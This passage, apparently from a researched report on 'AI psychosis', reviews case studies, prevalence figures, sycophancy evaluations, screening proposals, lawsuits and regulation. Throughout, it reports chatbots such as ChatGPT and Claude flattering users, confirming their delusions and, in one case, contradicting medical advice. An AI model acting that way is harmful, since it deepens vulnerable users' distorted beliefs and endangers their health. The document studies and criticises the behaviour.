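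Researchers in Denmark faced the same limitation. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they searched about ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that greater staff awareness probably explains part of the increase over time, but that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg".

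Two case reports from 2026 support different conclusions. In one, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose illness they attribute to substances. The chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it seems to have made matters worse even if the illness had another cause.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) reports a case that is harder to explain by existing illness. The patient, a student in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict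 the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

The case is strong evidence that a person can develop delusions during heavy chatbot use without a known illness, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the delusions. The student was not far past the ages of 18 to 21, when psychosis most often begins, according to Michigan Medicine. Emerging mania could also have driven the intense use, as with the showers in Sarma's example.

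Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group, studied ordinary conversations instead of patients. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, which they consider a likely minimum.

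Claude validated users' beliefs much more often than it invented false claims, which fits the idea that the delusions start with the users. But users also tended to build on the validation, and in most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew during the conversation. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not tell which users were already ill. The results also concern a different chatbot from the one Tan used, a year after his breakdown.

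The main percentages in this debate are easy to confuse because they are all small. The Vanderbilt researchers' 0.013% and OpenAI's figures count different things over very different periods, though the researchers write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

| Source | What it counts | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jongsma and colleagues | Adults with a new psychotic disorder | 0.027% | One year |
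| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | One week |
| *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* | Mental health patients with notes of chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% | More than three years |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Eight days |

### Why a trigger can still matter

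Even if ChatGPT was only a trigger, it could still have done harm, and the episode might not have happened without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person can withstand 10 units of stress, and that exams add 3, lost sleep 4, a personal worry 2 and nightly chats with ChatGPT 2. The total is 11, so removing any one of them would prevent a breakdown. But if the other stresses came to 12 without the chats, removing ChatGPT would not prevent the breakdown, though it might make it milder.

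Sakata treats chatbot use as a risk that people can reduce, and recommends in Slow Boring that doctors ask about it as they ask about alcohol or sleep. One of Tan's readers made a similar point in reply to the sceptics, calling chatbots a "trigger on tap" that people can access more easily than drugs, and often at a very young age.

The Danish student, Ms. A and the 17 Vanderbilt patients in their first episode are new-onset cases, so they count against the claim that chatbots affect only people already known to have psychosis. They do not refute the weaker claim that some vulnerability is necessary. Pierre and colleagues list many factors that a brief history could miss, including mild undiagnosed illness, caffeine, and a taste for the supernatural. The weaker claim is very hard to disprove, because a doctor can always take the breakdown itself as evidence of a hidden vulnerability. Sarma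 thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but admits that nobody knows for sure.

The new-onset cases have little bearing on Tan's case, because he had an earlier breakdown and does not claim to have been free of risk. The argument about preventable triggers does apply to him. He says that ChatGPT exacerbated his psychosis, which is compatible with almost everything Sakata says. His earlier breakdown, which he calls less severe, might offer a rough comparison, but he does not say when it happened or whether he was using a chatbot at the time. The exams, lost sleep and cannabis could also explain why the second breakdown was worse.

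## What Tan asks for and what has been done

In 2025 Tan started the AI Mental Health Project, which aims to prevent psychological harm from chatbots through education and advocacy. He says little more about it in his essay, and neither he nor the project seems to have made news in 2026, so it is hard to tell how active the project still is.

Tan also belongs to a support group for survivors of AI psychosis, where he has heard of people losing jobs, marriages and custody of their children. He doesn't name the group, but it might be the Human Line Project, which is also Canadian.

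### Public warnings

Tan knew about Sewell Setzer, a teenager who killed himself after prolonged use of the companion app Character.AI, but he saw no parallel because his own use of AI was less emotional. Tan thinks articles about a wider range of cases might have made him warier of sycophancy and brought him out of his delusions. He argues that all users should be warned of the risk, just as all smokers are warned about cancer even though not all of them get it.

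The comparison is imperfect because tobacco warnings rest on proof that smoking causes cancer, and nobody has proved that chatbots cause psychosis. But researchers have repeatedly shown that chatbots tend to agree with false beliefs, and a label could say so.

Some users have recognised themselves in other people's stories. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who believed that he and ChatGPT were training language models to feel empathy. He saw Allan Brooks on CNN and noticed that ChatGPT had told them both very similar things. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who found the Human Line group through a newspaper article about Brooks. But Brooks told Harrison Dupré that he gets as many emails from people still in a spiral, who insist that his discovery was real. Warnings probably work best on people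 who already have doubts, or before a spiral starts.

Public information has improved since 2024. Mind, a British mental health charity, now warns that AI psychosis has affected some people with no history of psychosis. AMI-Quebec suggests labels about "immersion", where a user spends more time with a chatbot than with people, and "deification", where a user treats it as an all-knowing source. ChatGPT reminds users that it can make mistakes, as a photograph in The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* shows, but this warning is much weaker than the one Tan wants.

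### Friends and psychiatrists

Tan's friends knew about his philosophical ideas, but not how much he was using ChatGPT. He asks people to watch regular chatbot users for grandiose thinking, poor sleep, sudden mood changes, withdrawal from others, and strange new projects or beliefs. He recommends non-stigmatizing language and warns that friends may not be able to end a spiral without help from a mental health professional. He is sure that going to the hospital at his friends' urging saved him from a more serious break.

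Friends can miss the problem even when they see the chats. According to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, and their enthusiasm encouraged him. They could hardly have checked the mathematics. His colleagues noticed that his work was slipping, and his 13-year-old son that he was withdrawn. Changes in behaviour may therefore be easier for friends to judge than the ideas. BCSS, a Canadian schizophrenia organisation, recommends asking about AI use when someone's behaviour changes, much as people ask about sleep and substance use.

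A primer in the Canadian Journal of Psychiatry similarly encourages Canadian psychiatrists to screen for risky chatbot use, especially among teenagers and young adults, as Kirkey (2026) reports in *Canada's psychiatrists urged to screen people at risk of AI 'chatbot psychosis'*. The primer suggests asking whether chats have become more frequent and intense, whether the chatbot is the patient's main confidant, and whether it has confirmed a belief that others doubted. It advises psychiatrists to ask without judgment, so that patients do not retreat further into the relationship with the chatbot.

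Tan would probably have answered yes to several of these questions in the autumn of 2024. But screening reaches only people who see a psychiatrist and answer honestly. Lena Palaniyappan, a McGill University psychiatrist who co-wrote the primer, told Kirkey that young people can be "fiercely private" about their chatbot use.

### Screening chats for psychosis

AI companies already scan chats for dangers such as attempts to obtain weapons or expose someone's private details. Tan wants them to use the same tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), to detect psychotic thinking. The chatbot could then pause the conversation, point out false beliefs or offer crisis resources.

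Existing tools can detect at least part of the pattern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, ran OpenAI's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. The tools flagged unwavering agreement in 86% of cases and flattery of Brooks as unique in 91%. But Adler chose a conversation he knew had gone wrong. To learn how often the tools raise false alarms, he would also have had to run them on ordinary chats. Milton therefore goes too far in concluding that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral.

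AI psychosis appears to be rare (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*), so false alarms could be as much of a problem here as in OpenAI's 0.07% estimate. Detection is also harder because, according to Milton, research has found that publicly available AI tools cannot distinguish delusional beliefs from role-play or artistic expression.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. Wrongly suggesting a break to 100 healthy people does little harm, but if ChatGPT contacts their families, some users will stop confiding in it, and others may face awkward or dangerous conversations at home. Brooks is nevertheless asking a court to make OpenAI automatically report delusional beliefs to users' emergency contacts.

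Screening also intrudes on privacy, since a company would be inferring a health condition from some of the most personal things people write. It could also worsen paranoid delusions. On his last evening before the hospital, Tan felt that superintelligent AI was watching him. A message from ChatGPT saying that it had flagged his chats could easily have strengthened that fear.

Companies also have to decide when to tell outsiders what they find. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned a ChatGPT account that allegedly contained discussions of violence by the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia, but it did not alert the police. Eight people died in the shooting the following February, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the families, Kirkey reports. But a plan for violence gives a company much clearer grounds to break confidentiality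 than a grandiose theory does, so a rule for threats would not settle what to do about users like Tan.

### Contradiction and the LEAP method

One clinical worry about Tan's suggestion that chatbots should point out false beliefs is that a person who is bluntly contradicted may defend a delusion harder, or stop trusting whoever challenges it. When Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks began to play down his beliefs in front of him and took the criticism to ChatGPT. Milton reports that ChatGPT replied with a long message on why he was not delusional. Tan recalls a similar experience in hospital, when the person he took for the Devil tried to remind him that he was in a psychiatric ward.

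Contradiction did eventually work for Brooks, though by then he was already looking for a second opinion. An earlier, more leading question to Google's chatbot, Gemini, had produced lavish praise. When he described his theory as a neutral hypothetical, Gemini put the odds that he had made such a discovery near zero. He then spent half an hour passing messages between Gemini and ChatGPT until he accepted that the theory was false.

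The Human Line group takes a gentler approach. Etienne Brisson, a Quebec entrepreneur, started it in 2025 while his uncle was in a psychiatric hospital after a similar episode. It had about 200 members in January 2026 and has since grown to about 400. The Hustle reports that its supporters use LEAP (listen, empathize, agree, partner), which people also use for other forms of psychosis. "Agree" means finding common ground without accepting the delusion, such as a shared wish for the person to sleep better.

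Moderators interview applicants by video before admitting them, because people in the middle of a crisis used to join and post long, often AI-written accounts of their delusions. New members then introduce themselves and read other people's introductions, which often resemble their own. Brisson and Brooks told Harrison Dupré that they have the most success with people who have already started to doubt their beliefs. The group does not seem to have published a success rate, and people who never doubt their beliefs are unlikely to join.

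A chatbot cannot simply copy this method, because its patience and constant availability help keep a spiral going, and its empathy could bring the user back. Palaniyappan told Kirkey that the best treatment is separation from the chatbot, with peer support and social therapy to replace it. The safest design may therefore be a chatbot that calmly declines to develop the belief and directs the user to another person. The newer GPT models that Sterna and colleagues tested did too little to direct the user to outside help.

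Tan's theory would also have been difficult to refute. Brooks says that scientific delusions can sometimes be proved wrong, but spiritual ones are a matter of personal belief. An expert can test a claim to have broken modern encryption, but there is no similar test for the view that everything is conscious, which some philosophers hold. A chatbot might have done better to question Tan's belief that he had a special role in saving humanity, or to ask how he was sleeping.

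### Sycophancy tests and changes to ChatGPT

Tan also asks for standardized sycophancy evaluations, so that companies prioritize the problem. A shared test would let outsiders compare models and notice when an update makes one more sycophantic. But companies could train models to pass the test without reducing sycophancy elsewhere, and a test made of single questions would miss problems that build up over months.

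Researchers have since published several tests, but none has become standard. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, is developing independent metrics and open-source guardrails, which are external filters that flag or block harmful replies. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the work, told BetaKit that the biggest challenge is finding real data on how conversations drift towards psychosis (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*). The Human Line Project has helped with this problem elsewhere by supplying much of the data for the Stanford study of 19 users, according to The Logic (2026).

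After withdrawing the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI designed GPT-5, released that summer, to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Milton reports that the company then worked with more than 170 mental health experts and says it reduced improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80%. This figure does not measure what happened to the users.

*DelusionEval*, the closest independent check, found that GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was about 69% lower than GPT-4o's. This looks consistent with OpenAI's claim, although the test used different conversations and a different measure. The improvement is probably real, but GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still high for a product with more than a billion users, even if the test deliberately used difficult conversations.

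OpenAI also has a commercial reason to limit its changes to ChatGPT. Some users were attached to GPT-4o's flattery, and members of a Reddit group about AI partners held virtual funerals before GPT-5 replaced it.

### A duty of care and the lawsuits

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. Tan argues that anyone who gives health advice or emotional support takes on this duty, and that AI companies in "therapeutic spaces" should meet equivalent standards. The standards he lists are competence, limits on confidentiality and mandatory intervention in a crisis.

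The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) says that millions turn to chatbots and wellness apps for unmet mental health needs, partly because there are too few providers. This is also a reason for caution, because a company that fears lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing mental health at all, and some users have nowhere else to go.

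A duty limited to therapeutic uses might not have covered Tan. He went to ChatGPT to discuss philosophy, and his chats became dangerous without looking like therapy. A rule that protected him would also have to cover ordinary conversation.

American courts may decide some of these questions first. Brooks sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2025, alleging that they cut short safety testing to release GPT-4o and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". He wants damages, reports to emergency contacts, warning labels, an independent monitor and regular disclosure of safety tests. OpenAI called his experience "incredibly heartbreaking" but had not filed a defence when Milton wrote about the case in March 2026.

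Brooks's case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve cases in February. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product, a different legal basis from a therapist's duty to a patient. The litigation still seems to be at an early stage. In August the judge approved lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

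Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that weeks of chats convinced him first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God, and finally led him to attempt suicide. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), his logs show that ChatGPT persisted after he said he worried that he was delusional. If so, he gave ChatGPT a far plainer warning than anything Tan reports writing. Like Brooks, Lines has chat logs to support his account, but he would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

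The families of Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven further suits in federal court, accusing OpenAI of negligence, among other things. A negligence claim normally requires a duty of care, so these suits could test Tan's idea more directly, although they concern harm to people other than the user.

### Attorneys general, state laws and Canada

Tan is encouraged by a letter to OpenAI, Meta and 11 other companies that he says 44 US attorneys general signed on September 5, 2025. His numbers are correct (Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* lists 13 recipients), but the National Association of Attorneys General had already announced the letter on August 25. On September 5 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote a separate letter to OpenAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies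 to improve chatbot safety* (2025). News stories about the second letter also mentioned the first, which probably explains why he got the date wrong.

| Date of letter | Signers | Recipients | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | 44 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Children's safety, including sexual conversations |
| September 5, 2025 | California and Delaware | OpenAI | ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers |
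| December 9, 2025 | 42 attorneys general | The same 13 companies | Harm to vulnerable users, including from delusional replies |

The December letter is much closer to Tan's campaign, although it came after his essay. In it, state attorneys general asked companies to reduce harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as Gizmodo reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. They wanted safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and gave companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to changes, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter cannot compel these changes, but attorneys general can sue.

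State laws have so far concentrated on suicide and children. In September 2025, California was close to passing SB 243, which lets people sue over harm from companion chatbots, LexisNexis (2025) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the next month. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require one for delusions. New York's law on AI companions also focuses on self-harm.

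Canada had no law regulating AI models in early 2026 and does not appear to have passed one since. Two bills, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the Online Harms Act, died in January 2025 when the government ended the session of Parliament. BetaKit reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised legislation for 2026 on deepfakes and data privacy. Laws on those subjects would not cover a chatbot that encourages an adult's delusions, so Tan's proposals for companies remain voluntary in his own country.
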